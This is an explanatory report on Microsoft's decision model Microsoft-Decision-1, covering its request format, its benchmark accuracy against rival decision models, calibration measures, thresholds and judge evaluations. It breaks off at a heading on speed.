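# Microsoft-Decision-1: benchmark results, speed comparisons and pricing

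## What is Microsoft-Decision-1, and what did Microsoft claim for it?

Microsoft-Decision-1 is an AI model for software that has to pick from a fixed set of answers. Microsoft released it on 9 October 2026 and sells it through Microsoft Foundry, its Azure platform for building and running AI applications. A program sends the model a situation, a question and the possible answers. The model returns a probability for each answer and writes no text. The industry calls this kind of model a decision model. Language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, produce text one token at a time. A token is the unit of text that models read and write and that providers bill for, and it is often part of a word. Decision models and language models share one job, sorting things into known categories, and Microsoft's launch claims concern only that job.

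### A ticket and three teams

PyTorchKR, a Korean developer forum, reprints a small example from Microsoft's usage guide in its write-up of the launch, *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시* (2026). A customer complains that an API, the interface through which one program calls another, returns 500 on every call, the code a web server sends when something has gone wrong on its side. The program sends the model this complaint as the "state", the material to judge, along with the question of which team should handle the ticket. It also supplies three options, each with a short description of what belongs there. The model returns the option it rates highest and a probability for every option. The probabilities below are invented to show the form of an answer.

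| Option | Description in the request | Probability (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Billing | Charges, invoices, and refunds | 0.02 |
| Engineering | Bugs, errors, and outages | 0.93 |
| Support | How-to and account questions | 0.05 |

A developer might then write a rule that sends the ticket straight to the engineers if the top probability exceeds 0.9 and otherwise leaves it for a person. Such a rule depends on calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. Of all the tickets with a top probability of 0.8, for example, the model should pick the right team for about 80%. *Microsoft's new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft advises developers to check the model and their thresholds on examples from their own intended use.

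The model can divide its probability only among the options on the list. It would therefore assign a ticket meant for the sales department to one of the three teams, perhaps with a fairly high probability. Developers can guard against this if they think to include an option such as "cannot tell", a feature that the consultant Vesa Nopanen singles out for praise (Nopanen (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1 available in Microsoft Foundry*).

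Microsoft's request format has three question types, labeled `choice`, `noul` and `score`. A `choice` question asks for a selection from a list. A `noul` question is a yes/no question, such as "Does this reply promise the customer a refund?", and its answer is a single number between 0 and 1. The term `noul` comes from Jev, an earlier decision model from the San Francisco company TypeSafe AI. A `score` question asks for a position on an ordered scale. Nopanen's example is rating an incident's severity as cosmetic, minor, major or critical.

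The number that comes back for a `score` question is an average. The levels count from 0, so the four severities run from 0 to 3, and each level weighs in according to its probability:

score = 0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃

If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 1.7, somewhat below "major". Because the score is an average, different sets of probabilities can produce the same score. An incident that is certainly major scores 2, and so does one that is equally likely to be minor or critical, although a duty engineer would want to treat them very differently. The response also contains the probability of each level, so a program can distinguish the two cases by checking those probabilities. PyTorchKR reports that Microsoft recommends using the scores to rank items and set thresholds, and advises against treating them as absolute grades.

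One request can include several questions about the same state. For example, a program could use one request to get a ticket's severity, the right team to handle it and whether the customer has written in before.

### Scoring in a single pass

Given the same ticket, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The word "engineering" might take one or two tokens. Putting it in a format that a program can parse takes several more, and a model that reasons before it answers may write hundreds of tokens first. Each token requires a separate pass through the model, and each pass can start only after the previous one has finished.

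Microsoft-Decision-1 uses single-pass scoring. It reads the input once, and the option probabilities come out directly, with no text generated. One common way to get this behaviour from a language model is to give every option a label and look at how strongly the model favours each label as the next token. If zᵢ is the raw score for option i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum in the denominator runs over the options on the list and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. A developer can also attach a separate output layer that produces the option scores. The caller sees the same thing either way.

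The time saved matters most when decisions run one after another. In the launch announcement, *Microsoft-Decision-1* (2026), Achint Srivastava, a vice president of software engineering in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer, gives the example that an extra 100 milliseconds on each of 20 consecutive decisions adds two seconds to the workflow. Microsoft-Decision-1 also produces less unneeded text. Kim and Qardahji (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations*, point out that many questions about an AI agent's work, such as whether it followed a policy, have a short and fixed answer, but a language model asked to judge them writes a paragraph.

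TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, advertises Jev as a model that "can't" hallucinate (Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*). In a narrow sense, this is true of any decision model. The fixed format prevents the model from inventing a fourth team or returning a sentence where the program expects a number, but the model can still assign a probability of 0.93 to the wrong team.

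Single-pass scoring also leaves no room for reasoning in steps. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, part of its documentation, recommends that developers ask questions a knowledgeable person could settle in a few seconds, and break up anything harder. For instance, instead of asking Jev to rate a start-up's pitch, a program should ask separately about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation, then combine the scores with its own formula. The advice concerns Jev, but the reason for it applies equally to Microsoft's model.

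The caller also gets no explanation, which may rule the model out for a company that must justify its decisions to customers or regulators, however accurate the model is. A sales demonstration that Microsoft (2026) published on its Foundry blog on 22 October gives some idea of which tasks suit the model. A fixed scoring formula, the older OpenAI language model GPT-4o and Microsoft-Decision-1 ranked the same fictional customers. All three agreed on a routine case, so the formula was enough there. In a second case, one customer, Apex, had the larger estimated deal but wanted only an exploratory meeting, while another, Summit, had a smaller pilot project with funding. The formula counted both meeting requests alike and ranked Apex first, but both models ranked Summit first. The next question was whether the seller could propose a rollout within the customer's deadline and budget, and selecting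 an action could not fully answer it. Microsoft wrote the cases with Summit as the intended choice, so the exercise is not evidence of accuracy. It does show that a decision model can pick up a difference that simple rules miss, but that it is not enough when someone has to draft a proposal.

### The base model and its limits

Microsoft built the model by further training (post-training) Qwen3.5-9B, a model of about nine billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, for this particular use. According to PyTorchKR's account of the Foundry model card, Microsoft trained it on public datasets and synthetic data that Microsoft made itself, and used no customer data.

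Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen3.5-9B, the numbers that make up the trained model, but Microsoft does not publish those of its version. Outsiders can use Microsoft's model only over a network, through Foundry or OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Any speed they measure therefore includes network delay. Testers can exclude that delay when they run an open model on local hardware.

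The model accepts only text and returns JSON, a standard data format. Its context window, the most text it can take in at once, is 32,768 tokens, or very roughly 25,000 English words. That is easily enough for a ticket or an email thread but may be too little for a long contract. Microsoft optimised the model for English and evaluated it in more than 20 other languages. Nopanen, who works in the Finnish market, noticed that Finnish and Swedish are not among them and advises Nordic customers to test the model with their own data first. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft does not intend the model for conversation, translation, summarisation or open-ended writing.

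Srivastava wrote in October that Microsoft would soon rebuild the model on other bases, including its own MAI models and OpenAI's. The first successor, Microsoft-Decision-1.1, which Microsoft (2026) announced on 18 November, instead builds on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. It accepts images, which the October model does not, and keeps the same base price. Figures for the two versions are easy to mix up, since Microsoft evaluated the newer one on a different and much larger set of benchmarks.

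### Jev and the releases that followed

Software that assigns probabilities to fixed labels is much older than these products. A conventional spam filter does this, but its makers have to train it for its particular labels. With a decision model, a developer describes the labels in ordinary words in the request and can change them from one call to the next. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, and Microsoft classifies the product that way in its model card. A class of commercial products built around the technique, with a common style of request, emerged in September 2026.

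Jev came first. Almeida, who had worked at OpenAI on the research behind ChatGPT, announced it in a post dated 14 September. The conference profile *Jev CEO* (2026) gives 15 September as the start of early access. TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One" model, after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive judgement, and trains it with a method meant to produce calibrated answers.

OpenAI followed at its developer conference on 29 September with the Decisions API, which *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) summed up in a heading as "Jev in ChatGPT". It builds on GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller language models, and accepts images as well as text. OpenAI's *Decisions* guide describes familiar question types, which let developers check a condition, select from fixed options or score something against a rubric.

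By 1 October Liquid AI, a company that specialises in small models, had its own model, d1, which copied Jev's interface. The question types have the same names, and Liquid AI's sample code calls d1 through TypeSafe's software library with a changed address. An earlier forum post, PyTorchKR's *Liquid AI, 문장 생성 대신 Jev 호환 API로 분류 / 라우팅* (2026), explains that developers who had already built on Jev could try d1 by replacing the key, the address and the model name. Meanwhile, volunteers and smaller companies were trying to reproduce Jev with open weights, and Microsoft later included several of their models in its comparison.

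Microsoft released its model on 9 October, 25 days after Jev's release. Its request format clearly draws on Jev's, with the same fields, the same three type names and an address that also ends in `systemone`. The replies may differ. Jev returns a separate confidence value with some answers, but PyTorchKR found no mention of one in Microsoft's documentation, so code that reads the replies may need changes. Microsoft put its model on general sale at once, whereas OpenAI kept the Decisions API in public beta until 22 October (OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026)).

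### The launch figures

Srivastava's announcement is the source of the accuracy and speed claims in the table. Nopanen and PyTorchKR both report the price.

| | Microsoft's figure | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Highest of the models compared | Average over 36 benchmarks with nearly 150,000 questions, which Microsoft kept out of the model's training |
| Speed | About 35 times faster than GPT-6 Sol | Median latency, the response time that half of all requests beat |
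| Price | $0.042 per million input tokens | Output tokens are free, there being almost no output to bill |

All three figures come from Microsoft, which chose the benchmarks and ran the accuracy and speed comparisons itself. The price matches Jev's to the tenth of a cent.

Reports of the announcement disagree because Microsoft edited it after publication. The most important change was the addition of Jev to the accuracy and calibration comparisons, according to an editor's note cited by PyTorchKR. On the first day, Microsoft therefore claimed the highest accuracy in a comparison that left out Jev, the best-known rival. Microsoft's model still ranked first for accuracy after Jev was added.

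The speed claim changed too. About an hour after publication, Srivastava's text still described Microsoft's model as 4.5 times faster than the runner-up, an open model called Quyet-1.0-Large. By 12 October, when Pogorelec reported on the launch, the runner-up was H2O-Lightning-4B v1.1 and the lead was 2.5 times. Both versions describe Microsoft's model as 35 times faster than GPT-6 Sol. Any article that gives Microsoft a 4.5-fold lead over its nearest rival uses the early figure.

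## How accurate was it on Microsoft's 36 benchmarks?

In Microsoft's comparison on 36 benchmarks, Microsoft-Decision-1 had an average accuracy of 83.5% and Jev had 82.3%. PyTorchKR took both scores from a chart in Microsoft's announcement. The benchmarks, some public and some private, contain 147,137 questions in all and cover routing, decisions about long inputs, safety and other tasks.

The gap is small. At these success rates, Microsoft's model would make 165 mistakes on 1,000 questions, about 7% fewer than Jev's 177.

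### What the score counts

To test a decision model on a benchmark, a tester sends each question's text as the state and the possible labels as the options. The model earns a point if its highest-rated option matches the answer key. A correct answer with a probability of 0.4 earns the same point as one with 0.99, so an accurate model can still give poor probabilities. Microsoft's model came third on calibration in the same chart.

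A company that wants to sort support tickets cannot use the 83.5% average to predict its own accuracy, because the benchmarks cover such different tasks. The average could come from similar scores on every task, or from 95% on simple routing and 65% on long documents. Scores are also hard to compare across tasks, because random guessing gets half of yes/no questions right but only a tenth of questions with ten options.

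Answer keys also contain mistakes, so even a perfect model would probably score below 100%. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) warns that decision models can inherit errors from the larger models used to train or evaluate them. If a language model wrote part of an answer key, a decision model that shares its errors would earn points for repeating them. Outsiders can look for such errors in a public benchmark but not in a private one.

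### The seven rivals

Microsoft compared its model with Jev 1.13.0, GPT-6 Luna Decisions (the model behind OpenAI's Decisions API) and five open-weight decision models: Quyet-1.0-Large, Surogate Rune 26B-A4B, deck-31B, H2O-Lightning-4B and Strands-Decider 2B. Microsoft's model came first, so the other seven all scored below 83.5%.

Microsoft's model has nine billion parameters, and it beat at least two models with more. Deck-31B has about 31 billion, and Rune has 26 billion, of which it uses about four billion for any one token. Strands-Decider is smaller, with about two billion. Size alone therefore does not explain why Microsoft's model came first.

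"Highest accuracy" means the highest among these eight models. PyTorchKR writes that developers had produced dozens of open models in the style of Jev by then, and Microsoft included five of them. Liquid AI's earlier d1 is not in the comparison.

Microsoft added Jev, a strong rival, only after publishing the original announcement. The original and revised versions both describe 36 benchmarks and nearly 150,000 questions, so there is no sign that Microsoft also changed the test.

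Srivastava claimed only that the model had the highest accuracy in the comparison as a whole, and a model can have the best average while losing on many of the individual benchmarks. Some coverage overstated this claim. 鲍 wrote in *速度是GPT-6 Sol的35倍！微软推出高速决策AI模型，36项测试准确率第一*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the model ranked first on all 36 benchmarks.

### What "blind" rules out

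Srivastava describes the benchmarks as "kept blind from training". A model that has trained on a test's questions can reproduce the answers from memory, so its score overstates how well it would handle new cases. If Microsoft kept the benchmarks out of its post-training, the model did not learn the answers at that stage.

The phrase refers to whole benchmarks, which makes it a stronger claim than one about test questions alone. Many public datasets have a training part and a test part, usually with the same source and labelling rules. A model trained on the first part scores higher on the second, even if those exact questions were not in its training data. Srivastava's wording suggests that Microsoft kept both parts out of training, but it is too brief to be sure.

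Microsoft had no such control over the base model, Qwen3.5-9B, which Alibaba trained before Microsoft began its own work. Models like this are normally trained on a great deal of web text, which can include questions from public benchmarks, sometimes with their answers. Qwen's training data may therefore have included some of the test material, and Microsoft's post-training would not have erased its effect. The same could be true of the rivals' base models. Such overlap would generally raise scores, but it would distort the ranking only if some models benefited more than others. Private benchmarks are much less exposed to this problem, which is one good reason to include them.

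A model can also train on tasks that closely resemble the test. Suppose Microsoft's synthetic training data included thousands of invented banking queries with labels such as "lost card" and "wrong fee", and one of the benchmarks asks models to sort real banking queries. The test would still be blind in Microsoft's sense, and the model would really be able to sort banking queries. But the score would be a poor guide to how well it handles maintenance reports from a wind farm, if nothing in the training data resembled them.

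A benchmark can also influence a model that wasn't trained on it, for example if developers build several versions and release the one that scores best. Luck alone would add little here because the test is so large. If Microsoft had picked the best of 20 equally good versions on the pooled questions, chance would have added about 0.2 points. Adjusting the training recipe after seeing where the model does badly could add more. Nothing in Microsoft's description indicates that it did this, but the word "blind" doesn't rule it out.

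Microsoft's promise covers only its own training, and Microsoft cannot know everything its rivals trained on. If TypeSafe trained Jev on one of the public benchmarks, Jev's score would be too high and Microsoft's true lead would be larger than 1.2 points.

The choice of benchmarks is probably the most important thing that "blind" doesn't cover. Microsoft chose all 36, and a different choice can move the scores by far more than the gap between the two leading products. For example, Microsoft tested the successor, Microsoft-Decision-1.1, on 102 benchmarks with more than 385,000 questions and reported an average accuracy of 78.8%. That is 4.7 points below the October model's figure, although Microsoft describes the newer model as more accurate. The larger set is probably harder. The newer model also led in only seven of nine categories.

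### Repeating the test

Four days after the release, Smith wrote that independent validation was still limited. Outsiders cannot repeat the full comparison, because part of it is private. They could repeat the public part if they knew which benchmarks Microsoft used, which questions it took from each and how it worded the options. The reports by Pogorelec and 鲍 give the number of benchmarks and questions but do not name any of the 36 benchmarks.

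The whole set would be cheap to run through Microsoft's model. If every question filled the model's context window of 32,768 tokens, the set would total about 4.8 billion tokens and cost about $200 at the list price. Most questions are far shorter, so the actual cost would probably be a small fraction of that.

The comparison site Benchmark Heaven runs a smaller but more open test of decision models called JevBench. According to Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026), the site publishes the program that runs the test, its public tasks and its scoring rules, so anyone can check at least that part of a result.

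The wording of the options matters because a decision model relies on their descriptions. For example, "how-to and account questions" is clearer than "support", which could mean almost anything. 鲍 reports that Microsoft altered the same requests in eight ways and that its model's decision changed in 1.3% of cases on average, but never when Microsoft reworded the option descriptions or reversed their order. If that result holds for the 36 benchmarks, the model's score depends very little on phrasing. The ranking could still depend on phrasing if a rival is more sensitive to it, since an unlucky choice of words might lower that rival's score by more than 1.2 points.

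In a later experiment, Kim and Qardahji used Microsoft-Decision-1 to judge the work of AI agents and sent 942 requests twice without changing anything. The verdict changed in 17 cases, or 1.8%, compared with a rate of zero for reworded options. One likely reason for the difference is that their system turns the model's probability into a pass or a fail at a fixed cutoff, so a tiny shift near the cutoff reverses the verdict. The top option in a list usually has a larger lead over the others. Random changes of this size almost cancel out over 147,137 questions and would typically move the pooled accuracy by less than 0.05 points.

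### How solid is a lead of 1.2 points?

The answer depends on how Microsoft calculated its average. One method is to pool all 147,137 questions and count the correct answers. The uncertainty then comes from the choice of questions: another set of the same size and kind would have given slightly different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For the gap between the two models it is

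√[(0.835 × 0.165 + 0.823 × 0.177) / 147,137] ≈ 0.0014

or 0.14 percentage points. The lead is more than eight times as large. Two standard errors on either side give a range of about 0.9 to 1.5 points, so chance in drawing the questions cannot explain Microsoft's lead.

If anything, the formula overstates this uncertainty, because it assumes the two models answered separate sets of questions. They answered the same ones, and both probably failed on many of the hardest. For example, if exactly one of the two models was right on 15% of the questions, the standard error would fall to about 0.10 points.

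The other method is to calculate a score for each benchmark and then average the 36 scores. A benchmark with 300 questions then counts as much as one with 30,000. The lead is the average of 36 separate gaps, some of which may favour Jev. If those gaps have a standard deviation of *s* points, then

standard error = *s* / √36 = *s* / 6

This treats the 36 benchmarks as a sample from all the tasks Microsoft might have tested. The table shows the result for three assumed values of *s*. The last column also assumes the gaps follow a bell curve.

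| Assumed spread of the gaps (*s*) | Standard error of the lead | 95% range for the lead | Benchmarks on which Jev would be ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | 0.5 points | 0.2 to 2.2 points | About 12 of 36 |
| 6 points | 1.0 point | −0.8 to 3.2 points | About 15 of 36 |
| 9 points | 1.5 points | −1.8 to 4.2 points | About 16 of 36 |

The lead is clearly different from zero only if the spread is below about 3.6 points. A larger spread is quite plausible, since two companies trained these models separately and the models probably have different strong and weak subjects. With a spread of 6 points, the range includes zero, and a different set of 36 benchmarks could easily have put Jev first.

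That wider uncertainty matters only for tasks beyond these 36 benchmarks, such as the one a developer is choosing a model for. With an average lead of 1.2 points and a spread of 6 points, Microsoft's model would be more accurate on a new task about 58% of the time, which is a weak reason to choose it without testing both models.

The two methods can produce different winners. Suppose one benchmark had 100,000 questions and the other 35 shared the remaining 47,137. If Microsoft's model led by 2 points on the large benchmark and trailed by half a point on each of the others, it would lead by 1.2 points on the pooled questions. If each benchmark counted equally, Jev would lead by about 0.4 points. These sizes are invented, and Microsoft's real benchmarks may be much closer in size.

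PyTorchKR describes 83.5% as the average of the 36 benchmarks. That wording is somewhat more likely to mean that each benchmark counts equally, but people also use it for pooled results. With the scores for each benchmark, readers could calculate both averages to see which one is 83.5%, and count how often each model won.

### Particular tasks and language models

Srivastava's announcement says the model outperforms both language models and other decision models. The ranking on the 36 benchmarks supports only the second claim, because the seven other models in it are all decision models. It does not include GPT-6 Sol, the language model in Microsoft's main speed claim.

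In Microsoft's internal trials, Xbox researchers used the model to sort more than 10,000 pieces of player feedback into predefined categories. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft called the results competitive in quality with those of GPT-6 Sol. Microsoft's Copilot team tried the model as a judge of chat and agent responses and found it competitive with GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. "Competitive" could mean slightly better or slightly worse, so these trials don't establish a ranking. They suggest that the model is good enough for some of the work that Microsoft would otherwise give to a language model.

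Microsoft ran a separate safety test with 5,250 requests from 11 benchmarks. It covered harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads). 鲍 relays Microsoft's statement that the model refused harmful requests and stayed useful for ordinary ones, but gives no score.

Kim and Qardahji published much more precise results in November, but only for the task of judging responses. They gave Microsoft-Decision-1 and 12 language models the same checks, for which they already had the correct verdicts. A judge can err by passing a bad response or failing a good one. Microsoft's model gives a probability that the response is acceptable, and the user decides how high it must be to pass.

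| Judge | Failing responses caught | Good responses passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft-Decision-1, pass mark 0.75 (the default) | 78% | 70% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1, pass mark 0.5 | 69% | 79% |
| Four OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol) | 75% to 78% | 78% to 80% |

At the default setting, Microsoft's model caught more failing responses than 10 of the 12 language models did. But a strict judge catches more failing responses because it fails more responses overall, both good and bad. The comparison is fairer at the lower pass mark, where Microsoft's model passed about as many good responses as the four OpenAI models in the table. There, it missed 31 of every 100 failing responses, while they missed 22 to 25.

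Microsoft's model is less accurate than the four OpenAI models at either pass mark. Its two success rates average 74% at both settings, compared with roughly 77% to 79% for the OpenAI models. The comparison is slightly rough because each language model's figures come from the checks it shared with Microsoft's model. Still, Microsoft's own staff ran this test and had no obvious reason to make their product look worse. On this task, a company that switches from one of those four language models to Microsoft-Decision-1 should expect to lose a few points of accuracy in exchange for faster and cheaper verdicts.

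## How far can its probabilities be trusted?

When software acts alone on every answer above a cutoff, its owner can predict the number of mistakes only if the model is well calibrated. Suppose Microsoft-Decision-1 assigns 1,000 support tickets to teams, each with a probability of 90%. If the model is well calibrated, about 100 tickets go to the wrong team, and the number would usually fall between 80 and 120. If the model is overconfident and its 90% answers are right only 80% of the time, about 200 go to the wrong team. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so the company could tell which case it was in only by checking the tickets.

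Good calibration also lets a company work out a cutoff from its costs. Say that a person can check a ticket for $1 and a misrouted ticket costs $10. Checking is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × $10 > $1

which means that p, the probability of the chosen team, is below 0.9. With the overconfident model, a ticket at 0.9 carries an expected loss of $2, so the company should have checked it. Underconfidence wastes money in a different way, because staff check tickets that the model would have sorted correctly.

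### Two measures of calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. A tester groups the answers by the probability of the top option and compares each group's average probability, its "confidence", with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. The table shows the calculation for an invented set of 1,000 answers.

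| Average probability | Answers | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 500 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.055, so the probabilities are off by 5.5 percentage points on average. The error is 10 points in the middle group, which matters a great deal to a developer whose cutoff is 0.75.

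Pooling different tasks can completely hide calibration errors. If answers given a 90% probability are right 98% of the time on ticket routing and 82% of the time on long documents, an equal mix of the two is right 90% of the time. The mix then has an ECE of zero, although the probabilities are wrong for both tasks.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and what turned out to be true. For yes/no questions it is

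Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability of "yes" and yᵢ is 1 if the correct answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower is better. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the answer is yes and 0.81 if it is no. For questions with more options, testers usually add up the squared differences for all the options.

The two measures can disagree, as three imaginary models show. Each answers the same yes/no questions, half of which have the answer yes.

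| Probability of the chosen answer | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.9 | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Always 0.99 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.098 |

The model that always returns 0.5 has a perfect ECE but is useless. Its Brier score is poor because that score also depends on how well a model separates yes cases from no cases. The other two models are equally accurate, and the third has a worse Brier score only because it is overconfident.

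### The score of 92.2

Srivastava's announcement describes the model's probabilities as "calibrated", but calibration is a matter of degree. In Microsoft's own comparison, the model ranked third for calibration, with a score of 92.2. The summary at the start of PyTorchKR's write-up includes this result but not the formula for the score, or the names and scores of the two models ranked higher. Both must have been less accurate than Microsoft's model, which ranked first for accuracy. A developer who needs reliable probabilities more than the highest accuracy might therefore prefer one of them.

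Without the formula, nobody can convert 92.2 into an expected number of mistakes. A natural guess is that Microsoft subtracted the ECE, in percentage points, from 100. If so, the model's probabilities are off by 7.8 points on average. With an error of that size at 90%, the 1,000 tickets would include about 178 mistakes if the model were overconfident, or about 22 if it were underconfident. The gap at 90% could be much smaller or larger than the average.

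The score is less likely to be 100 × (1 − Brier), because that would mean a Brier score of 0.078, which is surprisingly good for a model that gets 16.5% of questions wrong. On yes/no questions, a perfectly calibrated model with that error rate could not get below about 0.083. To reach that, it would have to be certain and right on two-thirds of the questions and give each answer a 50% probability on the rest.

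The score also covers a broad mix of tasks. If Microsoft pooled the answers before grouping them, overconfidence on some benchmarks may have cancelled out underconfidence on others, and the score for any one task could be considerably worse than 92.2.

### Repeated and reworded requests

A model's probabilities are also less useful if they shift when a request changes only in unimportant ways. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft named robustness, along with calibration, among the challenges in building the model. In Microsoft's test of eight kinds of altered requests, an average of 1.3% of decisions changed. Rewording or reversing the options changed none, so the other six kinds must have changed about 1.7% on average.

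That test counted changes in the chosen option. If an alteration lowers the probability of "engineering" from 0.93 to 0.88, the decision stays the same, but a program with a cutoff of 0.9 now sends the ticket to a person. Developers who rely on cutoffs therefore need to know how much the probabilities move, which the 1.3% figure does not measure.

Kim and Qardahji came closer to measuring this when they repeated requests, because their verdicts depend on a cutoff. With Microsoft's model, 1.8% of verdicts changed, compared with 3.5% for GPT-5.5, 4.6% for GPT-4.1 and 5.0% for GPT-4.1 mini. Kim and Qardahji did not repeat the requests with newer language models. They advise users to run borderline checks more than once when the result matters.

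Microsoft also tried the model in Microsoft Discovery, a system in which AI agents evaluate the results of experiments and revise their plans. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft reported that the model's scores were 46 times more consistent than those from a language model. That ratio depends heavily on how one measures consistency, and it doesn't measure calibration. A model can be perfectly consistent and still overconfident, for example if it always returns 0.9 for a kind of question it gets right 70% of the time.

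### Verdicts near the cutoff

Kim and Qardahji warn that the model's probability is not the chance that a verdict is right. For example, a response with a 0.65 probability of being acceptable fails at the default cutoff of 0.75. If that probability is accurate, the fail verdict has only a 35% chance of being right.

In one test, verdicts on 241 checks with probabilities within 0.15 of the cutoff (0.60 to 0.90) were right 51% of the time. This is weak evidence of poor calibration. Perfectly calibrated probabilities spread evenly over that range would give correct verdicts about 58% of the time, and chance alone could account for the difference in a sample of this size.

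The other verdicts were right 74% of the time, which is harder to reconcile with good calibration. A calibrated model's verdicts would be right more than 90% of the time when its probabilities were above 0.9 or below 0.1. Its average could still be 74% if many of the probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.6. Otherwise, either the model was overconfident or some of the verdicts treated as correct were wrong.

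The results at two cutoffs also show that a middling probability can tell users little. Lowering the cutoff from 0.75 to 0.5 let through another 9% of the good responses and another 9% of the failing ones, so a response in that range was no more likely to be good than one picked at random from the whole test. For this kind of work, users might reasonably have a person check everything between 0.5 and 0.75.

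### Moving the threshold

*How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Hamel Husain and Antaripa Saha, 2026) tested how much the choice of threshold matters. The test used 100 traces (logs of conversations and actions) from an AI agent that helps people lease apartments. People had already labelled each trace as passing or failing. A trace might fail because the agent botched a booking or didn't hand a case to a human when it should have. Each decision model received the same criteria and returned a probability that the trace contained a failure.

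The test covered six models: Jev 1.13, OpenAI's Decisions API, Liquid AI's d1 and d1-ultra, Perplexity's Decider 1.1 27B and Cloudflare's Clef Flash. It did not include Microsoft-Decision-1, so the results show how decision models generally behave but not how well Microsoft's performs.

The services flag a failure at 0.50 by default. Husain and Saha explain the danger with a hypothetical model that gives every failing trace 0.40 and every passing trace 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would separate the two perfectly, but the default would catch nothing. Real models give overlapping scores, so a lower threshold catches more failures at the price of more false alarms. Two measures describe this trade-off:

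- Precision is the share of flagged traces that really contain a failure.
- Recall is the share of failures that the model flags.

The test combined precision and recall in the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For example, a model with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 0.72.

Husain and Saha looked for the threshold with the best F1 for each model. A threshold looks better on the examples used to choose it than it will on new ones, so they recommend five-fold cross-validation. The tester divides the examples into five parts, chooses a threshold on four, measures the result on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing.

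They also set a minimum of 80% for both precision and recall, as a plausible requirement for an automatic alert. Only OpenAI's model, Perplexity's and d1-ultra had a threshold at which they met it. d1 and Clef Flash gained more from tuning than those three did, but still fell short. So tuning can help a model whose scores are in the wrong range, but it can't help much if the model gives similar scores to good and bad traces.

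The results are rough because they come from only 100 traces. If 40 of them contained a failure, a measured recall of 80% could easily be 13 points too high or too low. The best threshold for apartment leasing may also work poorly elsewhere, such as in insurance claims.

A threshold can sort traces correctly even when the scores aren't reliable probabilities. A hypothetical model that scores every failure 0.40 and every other trace 0.10 makes no errors at a threshold of 0.30, but the traces it scores 0.40 fail 100% of the time, not 40%. Husain and Saha treat calibration as a separate step that can make scores more useful as estimates of confidence.

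A common way to do this is temperature scaling. The developer adjusts all the probabilities with a single number, T:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

and chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled examples. A T above 1 makes the model less confident. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02 become 0.73, 0.17 and 0.11. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy does too. The method needs only the probabilities that the model returns, which means that developers can apply it to Microsoft's model without access to the weights.

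### Testing on representative examples

Microsoft and Smith both advise companies to test the model on their own examples. Smith also advises keeping people involved in decisions with serious consequences. The published 92.2 is a reason to include the model in such a test, but a company can't use it to choose a cutoff, because calibration depends on the data as well as the model.

The accuracy of a given score can change greatly with how common each answer is. Suppose a company uses the model to find documents with hidden instructions for an AI agent, and the model gives a score of 0.9 to 9% of the documents that contain them and 1% of harmless documents. On a benchmark where half the documents contain hidden instructions, a score of 0.9 is right 90% of the time. If only 100 of the company's own 10,000 documents contain them, the same rates produce 9 real cases and 99 false alarms, so a score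 of 0.9 is right about 8% of the time.

Calibration may also vary by language, according to Nopanen, who notes that Qwen3.5-9B supports many more languages than Microsoft evaluated. For a Finnish company, the model could pick the right team nearly as often as in English but assign far too high a probability to its wrong choices.

A useful trial needs a fair number of labelled examples. If 90% of 100 sampled answers above a cutoff are right, the true figure could be about 6 points higher or lower. With 400 answers, the margin is about 3 points. The examples should be a random sample of real requests, since clear-cut cases alone would make almost any cutoff look safe.

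Developers should repeat the trial when they change models. Microsoft says that Microsoft-Decision-1.1 is better calibrated than the October version, but better calibration could itself make an old threshold unsuitable. Suppose the October model's answers with a probability of 0.9 were right 80% of the time, and the new model's are right 90% of the time. A company that had raised its cutoff to compensate for the October model would now send too many tickets to its staff.

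## Is it the fastest decision model?

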